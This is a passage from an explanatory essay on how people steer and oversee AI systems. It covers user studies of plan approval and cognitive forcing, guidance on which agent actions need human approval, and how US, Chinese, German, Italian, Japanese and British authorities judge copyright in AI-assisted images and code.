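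Among people who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% of answers about flawed plans expressed trust that the plans would work. That figure overstates how careless people were, because trusting one of those plans was reasonable. The plan for paying a credit card bill counted as flawed but produced the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

The currency plan is a better test. It put two transactions into one step, and the agent missed one of them every time unless someone changed the plan. Yet 80–89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. Letting people edit it raised the success rate from zero to only 10–13%.

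People also damaged plans that were already correct. In the alarm task, which began with a correct plan, the success rate was about 92% without editing and 78% with it. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, whereas few users of the spreadsheet agent's Plan Mode edited theirs directly.

The trip to Japan went wrong at a later stage. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct individual actions got the right result in 22 to 23% of cases, compared with 3 to 6% for people who couldn't. Approving the plan could not have prevented this error, because the agent chose the itinerary afterwards.

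Across all six tasks, no arrangement reliably produced better results, and people found being involved at both stages more demanding. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. A current model should write fewer flawed plans, but then more of the plans people edit will have been right to begin with.

### Changing part of a plan

When a person objects to one part of a plan, the software can revise only that part or rewrite the whole plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches using AMBIPOM, a tool that draws a plan as a graph of subtasks for several AI agents. The user can select subtasks and request a change to those alone, or have the AI merge or split subtasks. A basic version allowed only feedback on the whole plan and simple manual edits.

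Thirteen people from an industrial research lab used both versions to correct plans. Targeted feedback took fewer conversational turns, and the tools for merging and splitting reduced mental effort. But the plans were slightly better with the basic version. The sample is too small to show that the extra controls made plans worse, though the results don't support the idea that finer control leads to better plans.

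Most participants preferred to review a plan before running it. But later in their sessions, they trusted the AI's help more and began to accept plausible intermediate results without checking them. They used language models frequently and had said beforehand that they tended to verify the output.

The researchers also had a language model repair 1,150 plans that they had deliberately broken. For targeted feedback, the model received only the selected part, and the software joined its revision to the rest of the old plan, so everything outside the selection stayed the same. But feedback on the whole plan also left at least 97% of the other subtasks unchanged on average, so the gain in stability was small.

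For the maths problems, the researchers ran the repaired plans to see whether they gave the right answer.

| Repair needed | Feedback on the whole plan | Targeted feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a subtask | 86% | 90% |
| Give a subtask to another agent | 86% | 80% |
| Add a missing subtask | 86% | 13% |
| Merge two parallel subtasks | 76% | 2% |

Targeted feedback worked well when the fault lay within one subtask and badly when the repair affected how subtasks fitted together, partly because the model wasn't given the rest of the plan. Giving it the whole plan raised the average success rate of targeted repairs from about 55% to 66%, still well below the 84% for feedback on the whole plan. A local edit is therefore good for correcting the date on Nora's invitation, but not for adding a second venue to the party.

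### Making people think before they accept

A well-placed checkpoint still fails if the person clicks through it without thinking. Designers can try to prevent this with *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

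In the ordinary designs, the AI's advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |

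Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost to bad advice. They would still have done better on these questions without any AI. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs were no better than immediate advice. The three designs did not differ reliably from each other, so this experiment can't be used to choose among them.

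Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked them slightly less on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also benefited most. People handled the AI's mistakes best when they trusted and liked the system least. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how willing people are to use it. But noticing an AI's mistakes also gives people good reason to trust it less, which may explain part of the link.

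They suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A 30-second wait at each of 100 prompts would take 50 minutes, while the same wait at five important ones would take two and a half. Mitchell and colleagues propose a version of making people choose first, in which reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. This would also be too slow for every command.

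### Which actions should wait for a person

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced guidance on this question, with contributions from researchers, AI companies and governments. The contributors accept that people can't approve every action in an agent's long chain of actions. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can review other actions in batches, watch the agent as it works, or use AI to help monitor it.

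Singapore's government framework for AI agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. These recommendations fit the evidence on rare and frequent prompts, but they are based more on current practice and expert judgement than on experiments comparing checkpoint placements.

The Singapore contributors also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for small, reversible actions, but a good record is weak evidence that an agent won't cause a rare disaster. An agent that causes a disaster once in every 2,000 actions on average has about a 61% chance of completing 1,000 actions without one. The record may also look better than it should, because reviewers who miss most errors will report few of them.

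People also need ways to intervene between checkpoints. The Singapore guidance calls for controls that the agent can't disable and that let a person pause, redirect or stop it and reverse what it has done. Anthropic has found that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, so some of them may already be replacing approval with supervision. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown to let the user cancel, then a chance to undo the action. If Nora's agent moves an old guest list to the trash, she can ignore the countdown and still restore the list the next day.

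## What the US Copyright Office counts as human control

According to the US Copyright Office, a person who writes hundreds of prompts and keeps the best picture is not the author of that picture. A person who draws a sketch for the model to work from, or builds a picture out of separately generated parts, may own the copyright in the sketch or the arrangement. Working in steps can therefore give someone rights that repeatedly generating new pictures from prompts can't, but only some kinds of steps count, and liking the result doesn't affect whether they do.

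### Ideas, expression and effort

American copyright law protects a work's expressive elements but not the idea behind them. Anyone can write a song about a man who can't cook, so if Nora writes one, she owns only her words and notes. She also has to have made them herself. The Supreme Court has described an author as "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

Copyright requires very little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court said that "even a slight amount will suffice", but held that hard work alone does not earn copyright. A snapshot taken in a second can therefore qualify even if a picture made through weeks of prompting does not.

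The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies these rules to generative AI. It draws on older disputes in which one person directed another's work. In one, a man gathered maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them. The court accepted him as the author because the printer only carried out his instructions mechanically. In another, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do. She was not an author because she supplied ideas and the programmers wrote the code.

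The Office thinks today's AI systems are more like the programmers than the printer. It accepts that a future system might give people enough control to make the machine's part mechanical, and says it may then reach a different conclusion.

### The cat with a human hand

To show why prompts aren't enough, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified fog, soft light, a centred composition and "highly detailed wood". The resulting picture showed a cat with glasses and a pipe, but no detailed wood. Gemini also filled in the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

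The missing wood and the cat's breed are different problems. A better model would be more likely to include the wood, and image models have improved a lot since January 2025. But even a model that follows every instruction has to choose the breed if the prompt doesn't mention it. Nora could specify the breed, the length of the whiskers and the headline on the newspaper, but the model would always have more details to decide.

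The Office also argues that if one prompt can produce many different pictures, the prompt can't have determined what any of them looks like. This argument is weaker than it seems, because some image generators let the user fix the *seed*, a number that sets the starting noise, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture every time. Nora could then get the same breed of cat twice, but she would have no more say over which breed it was. The Office writes that the issue is the degree of human control, not the predictability of the outcome. Its case therefore depends mainly on the details that the model fills in.

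In response to the Office's call for comments, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed. They argued that someone who gives an AI enough detail should count as the author if the output reflects her original conception. The Office replied that even a prompt full of expressive detail doesn't control how the system turns it into a picture. Many systems also rewrite prompts, which further separates the person's words from the result.

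A prompt can still contain something its writer owns. If Nora writes the full lyrics of Daniel's song in her prompt and the singer performs them, she owns the words in the recording. By the Office's reasoning, asking for a slow tempo and a warm mood would give her no rights in the melody.

### Re-rolling the dice

Prompting usually involves trial and error, and several commenters thought this should count as human control. One compared a person who keeps revising a prompt to a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas looks right. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, instead compared that person to someone spinning a roulette wheel until it lands on a number they like.

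The Office sided with the Guild. It dismissed the time spent on revisions because copyright doesn't protect effort, and it argued that a revised prompt works the same way as the first. Revising is "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. In the Office's view, a user who accepts a picture is accepting the system's interpretation of her request.

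This is partly a claim about how well prompting works. Vafa and colleagues' experiment gives it some support, since blind rewrites achieved about half the improvement that people's own revisions did. The other half suggests that people's revisions did move the results towards the target picture. The Office could accept this and still say that the revisions conveyed better ideas while the model supplied the expression.

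Some commenters proposed that a person could become the author by adopting a result she hadn't planned. The theory comes from a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings. The court suggested that an engraver who made an accidental mark when startled by thunder could claim it as his own. But in that example the engraver made the mark with his own hand. The Office adopted the view that "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". Professor Daniel Gervais gave the example of a person who goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds exactly what she had in mind, though she did not paint it.

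### Drawings, regions and arrangements

The Office treats a drawing differently from a prompt because viewers can see the person's expression in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing from the head, then gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The resulting picture, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The Office registered it in 2023, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained visible. Kashtanova gave up any claim to the realistic nose and lips, the lighting and the shadows.

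Supplying an image isn't always enough to get the output registered. For *Suryast*, the applicant gave an AI app his own photograph and asked for it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused registration, partly because the output did not clearly show his photograph.

People can also get copyright protection by changing or arranging what the AI produces. The Office's example is a Midjourney tool that lets the user select part of a picture and regenerate it with a new prompt. Midjourney's demonstration turns a meadow trail into a stream. The Office writes that, unlike prompts alone, such tools can let a user "control the selection and placement of individual creative elements". Whether the changes are creative enough depends on the case, and choosing and arranging only two or three elements generally doesn't qualify.

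This distinction is not clear-cut, because someone who inpaints a region still writes a prompt for it and accepts what the model generates, so each edit may just be another one-shot generation on a smaller area. The Office deals with this by recognizing copyright in the arrangement of the parts but not in the parts themselves. If Nora puts a generated oven, cake and dog into one picture along with a dozen other objects, she may own that combination of objects and their placement, but someone else could still copy the dog.

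| What the person contributes | What copyright may protect |
|---|---|
| Prompts, however many | Nothing the AI generated |
| A choice of one finished output | Nothing the AI generated |
| Her own drawing or text, still perceptible in the output | The drawing or text |
| Many generated parts that she selects and places | The selection and arrangement, but not the parts |
| Her own creative changes to an output | The changes |

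Building a song by choosing between two takes of each section doesn't clearly fit any category in this table. Nora makes eight selections, which is more than two or three, but the software sets the order of the sections and she has no control over the options. Her copyright claim would be stronger if she also moved sections around, cut a verse in half or rewrote the lyrics.

### Four works before the Office

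The first well-known case involved another work by Kashtanova, a comic book called *Zarya of the Dawn*. The Office had registered the whole comic before learning that Midjourney had generated its images. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covered the text and the selection and arrangement of the images and text, but not the images themselves.

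Jason Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in September 2022. He had recently won a Colorado State Fair competition with the picture, as 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist* recounts. His application did not mention AI, but the Office had seen the news coverage and asked how he had made it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit that followed, describes how Allen made the picture. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. He also used a feature that makes four variations of a chosen image. After picking an image he found acceptable, he fixed details in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software.

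At four images per prompt, he had at least 2,496 to choose from. Picking one takes about 11 bits of choice, fewer than the 16 bits Nora would get by picking one of four takes for each of eight sections. This count leaves out any influence he had on the images by rewording his prompts. The Office treats prompts as ideas.

The Office didn't dispute that Allen had added something creative in Photoshop. It offered to consider registering those changes if he would *disclaim* the Midjourney image, which means stating on the application that his claim did not cover it. He declined, and the Office refused the registration, then upheld its refusal after each of his two requests for reconsideration. The Office says he could probably have registered the work with the disclaimer, so the dispute is over how much of the picture he can claim rather than whether artists may use AI.

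Kent Keirsey made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* without drawing anything. He generated an image and then inpainted one region after another. In January 2025 the Office registered the picture for the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. Allen had also used AI to generate everything in his picture before the Photoshop edits, but he chose among whole images, whereas Keirsey decided what to put in particular places.

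The fourth work is a simpler case because the applicant, computer scientist Stephen Thaler, said his "Creativity Machine" had made the picture by itself. The Office refused to register it, and a federal court agreed in 2023. In 2025 an appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, observing that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow or children.

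The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. That leaves the appeals court's decision in place but doesn't mean the justices endorsed its reasoning. Because Thaler had claimed no creative role for himself, the courts didn't have to decide how much human control is enough, a question that *Allen v. Perlmutter* does raise.

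### Allen's case against the Office

Allen sued in September 2024, and in August 2025 he asked the court for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises his argument that the law requires only a spark of creativity, and that a picture that won an art competition plainly has one. He used more than 600 prompts to produce a specific picture he had in mind, choosing its genre, tone, colours, style and degree of realism. In his view, the Office is policing his methods when it should be looking at his creative decisions.

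Allen's main precedent is an 1884 Supreme Court case about Napoleon Sarony, a photographer. The defendant argued that a photograph has no human author because a camera makes it. The Court disagreed, because Sarony had posed his subject, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen says that he, like Sarony, used a machine to give visible form to his own conception. According to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, he answers the re-rolling argument by saying that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a mental image, not throws of the dice.

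Other critics object to the Office's wording. The Office has long asked whether a human or a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jason Allen v. Shira Perlmutter complaint* (2024), no federal court has used that phrase in a copyright decision. Edward Lee, a law professor who writes for that blog, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025, according to Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

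### The Office's reply

In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office objects that most of the creativity in the picture wasn't Allen's. It says it never found the picture insufficiently creative. The phrase about traditional elements dates from a 1965 report by the head of the Office, and the brief presents it as simply restating what courts had already held.

The Office accepts that photographers can be authors, but says Allen did nothing comparable to posing a sitter or arranging the light. "Renaissance art" is an idea for a style, and thousands of pictures could fit it. The brief compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. Even a photographer's copyright doesn't cover everything in the picture. In a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders, the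 court held that the copyright did not cover the pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

The brief cites pictures and instructions from the time as evidence that Midjourney gave its users little control. Someone asked for a happy white bunny with low ears and got four pictures in which several bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced 12 different pitchers. Midjourney warned in its guide that a user who asked for a party with no cake would probably get a cake.

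These examples show that short prompts left much of the image to Midjourney. They are weaker evidence about Allen, who wrote many prompts and could learn from each result. The Office couldn't examine his prompts because he refused to disclose them, saying that disclosure "could have the effect of explaining a magic trick". That secrecy also hurts his case. If he had written down what he was picturing and kept his prompts and the resulting images, a judge could see whether the images had been getting closer to what he pictured.

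### Is careful prompting like photography?

The Office counts a photographer's choices of angle, location, speed and exposure as control, even if she takes 600 shots of a fox and keeps one. She doesn't control the fox, and she learns from her failures much as Allen did, but she still makes those choices. The Office says something similar about Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land but chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to place the paint.

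If the photographer steps to the left, the view shifts accordingly and the fox stays the same, whereas a Midjourney user in 2022 who added "seen from the left" to her prompt might have got a different fox in another forest. The photographer can therefore adjust one thing and keep the rest, which is also why local edits are useful. But this comparison favours photography partly because Midjourney was hard to direct in 2022.

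According to the brief, nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, and at each stage he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. The earlier prompts could still have influenced the result through Allen himself, who presumably reworded his prompts in response to what he had seen. The claim that he could only accept or reject is hard to reconcile with the Office's own description of the variations feature, which let him ask for new images resembling one he liked. He was still choosing among whole images, but he didn't have to start over each time.

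The Office also says in a footnote that the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that can edit a picture from plain English instructions. Editing this way is closer to the photographer's step to the left. If Nora tells such a model to turn the fox's head and the rest of the picture stays the same, the Office can't say that she had to accept or reject the whole. It could still say that the model drew the new head, but after 30 such instructions she might have a claim to the overall arrangement, as Keirsey did.

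The court does not appear to have ruled yet. In June 2026, the latest development listed on Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page was the Office's January brief. The eventual ruling may be narrow. The Office argues that the judge should ask whether its decision was reasonable on the record it had, which is an easier standard to meet than being right. It also argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send his application back for reconsideration and can't order the Office to register the picture.

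### Who made it and who wanted it

The Office asks whether a person made the expression in the result. The steering test is whether the result follows what she wants. Someone can pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose Nora imagines a cover picture of Daniel beside a smoking oven, types one sentence and gets exactly the picture she had in mind. If she had imagined a different picture, she would have typed something else and perhaps got that instead. She has steered the result well, but by the Office's reasoning she owns no copyright in it. If she instead spends an hour arranging 20 generated objects into a cover, she may well own the copyright in the arrangement, even if the result is cluttered and she dislikes it.

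In Vafa and colleagues' second experiment, people steered the output better by choosing among trained variations than by rewriting prompts. Yet the Office gives no more credit for choosing one finished output than for prompting. It gives much more credit for a sketch, although a rough sketch may leave out most of what its maker cares about.

Local edits strengthen a copyright claim under this test because they leave identifiable decisions about what goes where. Approving a step does not. If Nora's image tool stopped 20 times to ask whether it should continue and she clicked "yes" each time, she would have no better claim to the picture than if it had never asked. Most of a song plan wouldn't strengthen her claim to a song either. She would own any lyrics she wrote into it, but a list of styles to include or avoid is a set of ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

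Because the Office looks at how a picture was made, someone who wants copyright has reasons to work in steps beyond improving the picture. She might redraw a corner she was already happy with, or save a record of every edit in case the Office asks. She could also hold copyright in part of her image while someone else with an identical image holds none.

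## How courts outside the United States judge prompts and revisions

Courts in China and Germany have accepted that someone can become the author of an AI-generated work by revising their prompts, which the US Copyright Office denies. But such claims are hard to win. In 2026, a claimant in Munich lost because he had left too many decisions to the AI, and claimants in Genoa lost because they couldn't show that they had made enough decisions themselves.

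### A picture that a Beijing court protected

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu*. Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted it online, and Liu had used it to illustrate a poem without asking. The court held that Li was the author and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. It counted his choice of prompts, his settings and his changes after seeing early results as intellectual input. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the court reasoned that the originality in a person's prompt makes the output their own expression.

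The US Copyright Office treats a revised prompt as just another idea, but the Beijing court saw Li's revisions as aesthetic choices visible in the result.

Li could also show that changing individual prompts or settings produced different pictures, but that alone doesn't pass the steering test. Asking for an older woman and getting one in the same pose would have been stronger evidence.

Later Chinese courts have asked for evidence of how an image was made. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim to pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the claimant could neither reproduce them nor supply records of how they had developed. The Beijing Internet Court itself refused to protect a picture of a cat pendant when the claimant offered a re-enactment of the process instead of records made at the time. Under these rulings, revisions may still support a claim, but only if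 the claimant has kept records of them.

### Three logos in Munich

The Munich District Court (2026) heard a similar argument about three AI-generated logos. The claimant compared repeated revision to carving a statue out of stone step by step. He also argued that a single prompt could be enough if he had prepared and tested it carefully.

The court accepted part of this. It said that a person's influence can build up over successive prompts, but that the person's creative elements must dominate the output (AG München, 2026, official German text). The law firm CMS lists carefully designed prompts, individual settings and selective revision as possible ways to meet this test. The logos failed it because, according to CEPIC's *AI litigation in Europe*, the court considered the prompts generic and attributed the creative decisions to the AI. Copyright therefore doesn't stop other people from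 using the logos, though trademark or design law still may (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

"Dominate" sets a high standard, given how many details an image model fills in by itself. The comparison with a sculptor also fits some kinds of revision better than others. When Nora inpaints the number on the cake, she leaves the rest of the picture alone, as a sculptor does with the ear when chipping at the nose. If she re-rolls the whole picture, she replaces all of it, as if the sculptor had started over with a new block of stone.

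Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral is an example of a stronger copyright claim. Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* contrasts the Munich ruling with a 2025 decision by Cologne's higher regional court about the window, which has 11,263 glass squares. A computer program calculated their arrangement, but Richter had already picked the 72 colours and decided how the patterns should mirror each other. Afterwards, he changed by hand any shapes that happened to look like numbers or faces. His program was also much simpler than an image model, so it determined far less of the result.

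In April 2026 the higher regional court in Düsseldorf ruled on an AI-generated picture based on a photograph of a dog under water. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* explains that such a picture doesn't automatically infringe the photographer's copyright. But anyone who wants copyright in an AI image has to prove significant creative influence over it, according to heise online's *AI images in copyright law*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes that even numerous instructions don't help if they are general and leave the creative decisions to the AI, which would also apply to long sessions.

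### Japan's guidance and Britain's old rule

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs distinguishes attempts from revisions in non-binding guidance from March 2024. Under the guidance, making many attempts or picking one output from many doesn't earn copyright by itself, but checking each result and changing the instructions in response might. On this view, the number of prompts Jason Allen used, 624, wouldn't support a copyright claim by itself, but the changes he made between them could. The guidance also says that copyright normally protects a person's creative additions and edits to an output.

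Britain may grant copyright without requiring revisions. Since 1988 its law has treated the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as the author, and Ireland has a similar rule. Typing a single sentence into an image generator might count as making those arrangements. But A&O Shearman, a law firm, notes that Parliament never settled how such a work could meet the separate requirement of originality. British courts have not yet applied the rule to a language model's output, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026).

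### Six prompts in Genoa

Italian Brainrot is a set of AI-generated meme characters with mock-Italian names, such as a shark in sneakers. A French rights-management company and two creators, based in Indonesia and Brazil, asked a court in Genoa for an urgent order against a line of trading cards, figures and sticker albums. The Tokyo Ticker (2026) reports in *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* that the judge refused the request on 6 November 2026. The newsletter relies largely on another outlet's reading of the decision.

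The main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the lead character, with six prompts over about 14 minutes, plus a seventh whose result the creator discarded. The judge described the session as "only 15 minutes" and allowed that it might have some circumstantial value, but did not accept it as a sign of authorship. The claimants also filed an unsigned list of characters and a description of the creative process that they could not prove.

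Italy changed its copyright law in September 2025. The law now protects "human" works of intellect (Apa and Marchisotti, 2025, *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*). It covers works people make with AI tools only if they are "the result of the author's intellectual work" (translation from Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026). Neither phrase sets a minimum number of prompts or amount of time.

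The session's 15-minute length should carry little weight by itself, because it limits only the decisions made during the session. The creator might have spent a week drawing the character beforehand. In that case, the claimants would have needed to produce the drawings as evidence, and the order as reported mentions none.

In this interim decision, the judge asked only whether the claimants were likely to hold a copyright. The claimants have kept an unfair competition claim for a full trial, where they could also bring better evidence. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a separate American dispute over who, if anyone, owns Tung Tung Sahur, one of the best-known characters.

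### What a log can prove

Italian courts apply the ordinary rule that whoever claims a right must prove it, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The Genoa judge therefore did not have to find that the creators lacked control. The lawyer Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI*, concludes that people who create something must now also be able to show they are its authors.

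Step-by-step generation helps with this because it leaves a record, in which each prompt, edit and rejected version can have a date and a picture attached. But the record doesn't always show how much control a person had. An experienced illustrator might work out a whole composition in her head and describe it in one long prompt, which leaves a single entry in her log. Someone else could have a much more impressive record with little control over the image, by asking for a slightly bluer sky 50 times or having an agent write the 50 requests overnight.

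A made-up calculation shows how padding spoils the evidence. Suppose half of all claimants really shaped their pictures, and 80% of those have long logs, compared with 20% of the rest. A long log then makes it four times as likely as not that the claimant shaped the picture:

odds after seeing the log = odds before × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1 × 4

Suppose courts start to reward long logs, and the other claimants learn to produce them just as often. The ratio becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.8, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The judge learns nothing from the log's length, but the illustrator who wrote one careful prompt still looks worse than everyone else.

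A judge would do better to look at what the revisions did. If Nora asked for the oven to move left, the judge could check whether it moved and whether Daniel's face stayed the same. A dated sketch or note of her goal would help too, as it would have helped Allen. An expert could also revise Nora's first prompt without knowing her goal, similar to Vafa and colleagues' blind rewrites, to see whether the results come as close to her sketch as her own did.

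If Nora runs the model on her own computer, she can save the seed and settings and replay the whole process, leaving out one revision at a time. This is harder with a hosted service such as ChatGPT, because the company may change or withdraw the model before the case reaches court. Replaying the process on a newer model would mostly show what that model does.

### Who wrote the agent's code?

These problems matter most for software, because companies sell it under copyright licences and AI now writes much of it. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) collects several estimates of AI's share of new code. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman puts his company's share at about 80%. One industry report estimates that AI writes around half of all new code.

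Guadamuz argues that if AI output never has copyright, much of the code in one of the world's most profitable industries is in the public domain. Either that is true, or the law has to adapt, or existing law can already protect the code. He traces the popular belief that AI output has no copyright to a few well-known American cases, including Allen's and Thaler's, and doubts that they settle the question. The Beijing and Munich rulings support his doubt because both courts left room for authorship through prompting, but neither case was about code, and the Munich claimant lost.

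The percentages also measure who produced the text of the code, which is only part of what determines copyright. If a developer writes a function and an AI fixes a bug in it, her expression may still be recognisable in the corrected version. FSFE thinks she can keep her copyright in that case. A count of AI-generated lines doesn't measure how many of them still contain a developer's expression.

Suppose Nora asks a coding agent to build a website for Daniel's party. The agent requests permission to run 60 commands, and she reads and approves each one. Her approvals give her no more claim to the code than they would to a picture. Refusing five commands wouldn't strengthen her claim either, because a refusal removes an action without adding any expression of her own.

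Next, the agent proposes a plan with separate modules for the guest list, the map and the photos. Nora has a better claim to copyright if she designs this structure herself than if she accepts the agent's plan unchanged, which resembles choosing a finished picture. FSFE compares a program built from generated modules with the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose author kept copyright in the arrangement of the images but not in the images themselves. It advises developers to structure their programs themselves and use AI to help implement them.

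Edward Lee, the law professor who backed Allen, goes further in *Vibe Coding Authorship*. He argues that people who make an original selection and arrangement through vibe coding already qualify as authors under long-standing American precedents. This selection and arrangement could include a program's architecture or what it displays on the screen.

This argument is harder to make for software than for comics, because copyright doesn't protect what a program does. If any sensible party website would keep the guest list apart from the photos, that division reflects the job more than Nora's creativity. She has more freedom in the design of the pages.

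The Munich test could be harder for her to meet, because her creative elements would have to dominate the code. Under the Beijing court's reasoning, 30 detailed revisions might help her if they were creative choices and not just bug reports. In Britain, she might count as the author after one prompt if the courts can resolve the problem of originality.

For now, few developers can be sure which parts of such a program they own. In Bloomberg Law's *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (2026, reproduced by the law firm McKool Smith), the lawyer Susan Goldsmith says the "jury is out" on whether directing an AI to write code can amount to authorship. The uncertainty also affects people who give software away. Some free software licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms, and a developer can impose that condition only on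 code she holds copyright in. If an agent wrote all the code and she only approved the steps, a company may be able to use it in a closed product and ignore her licence.
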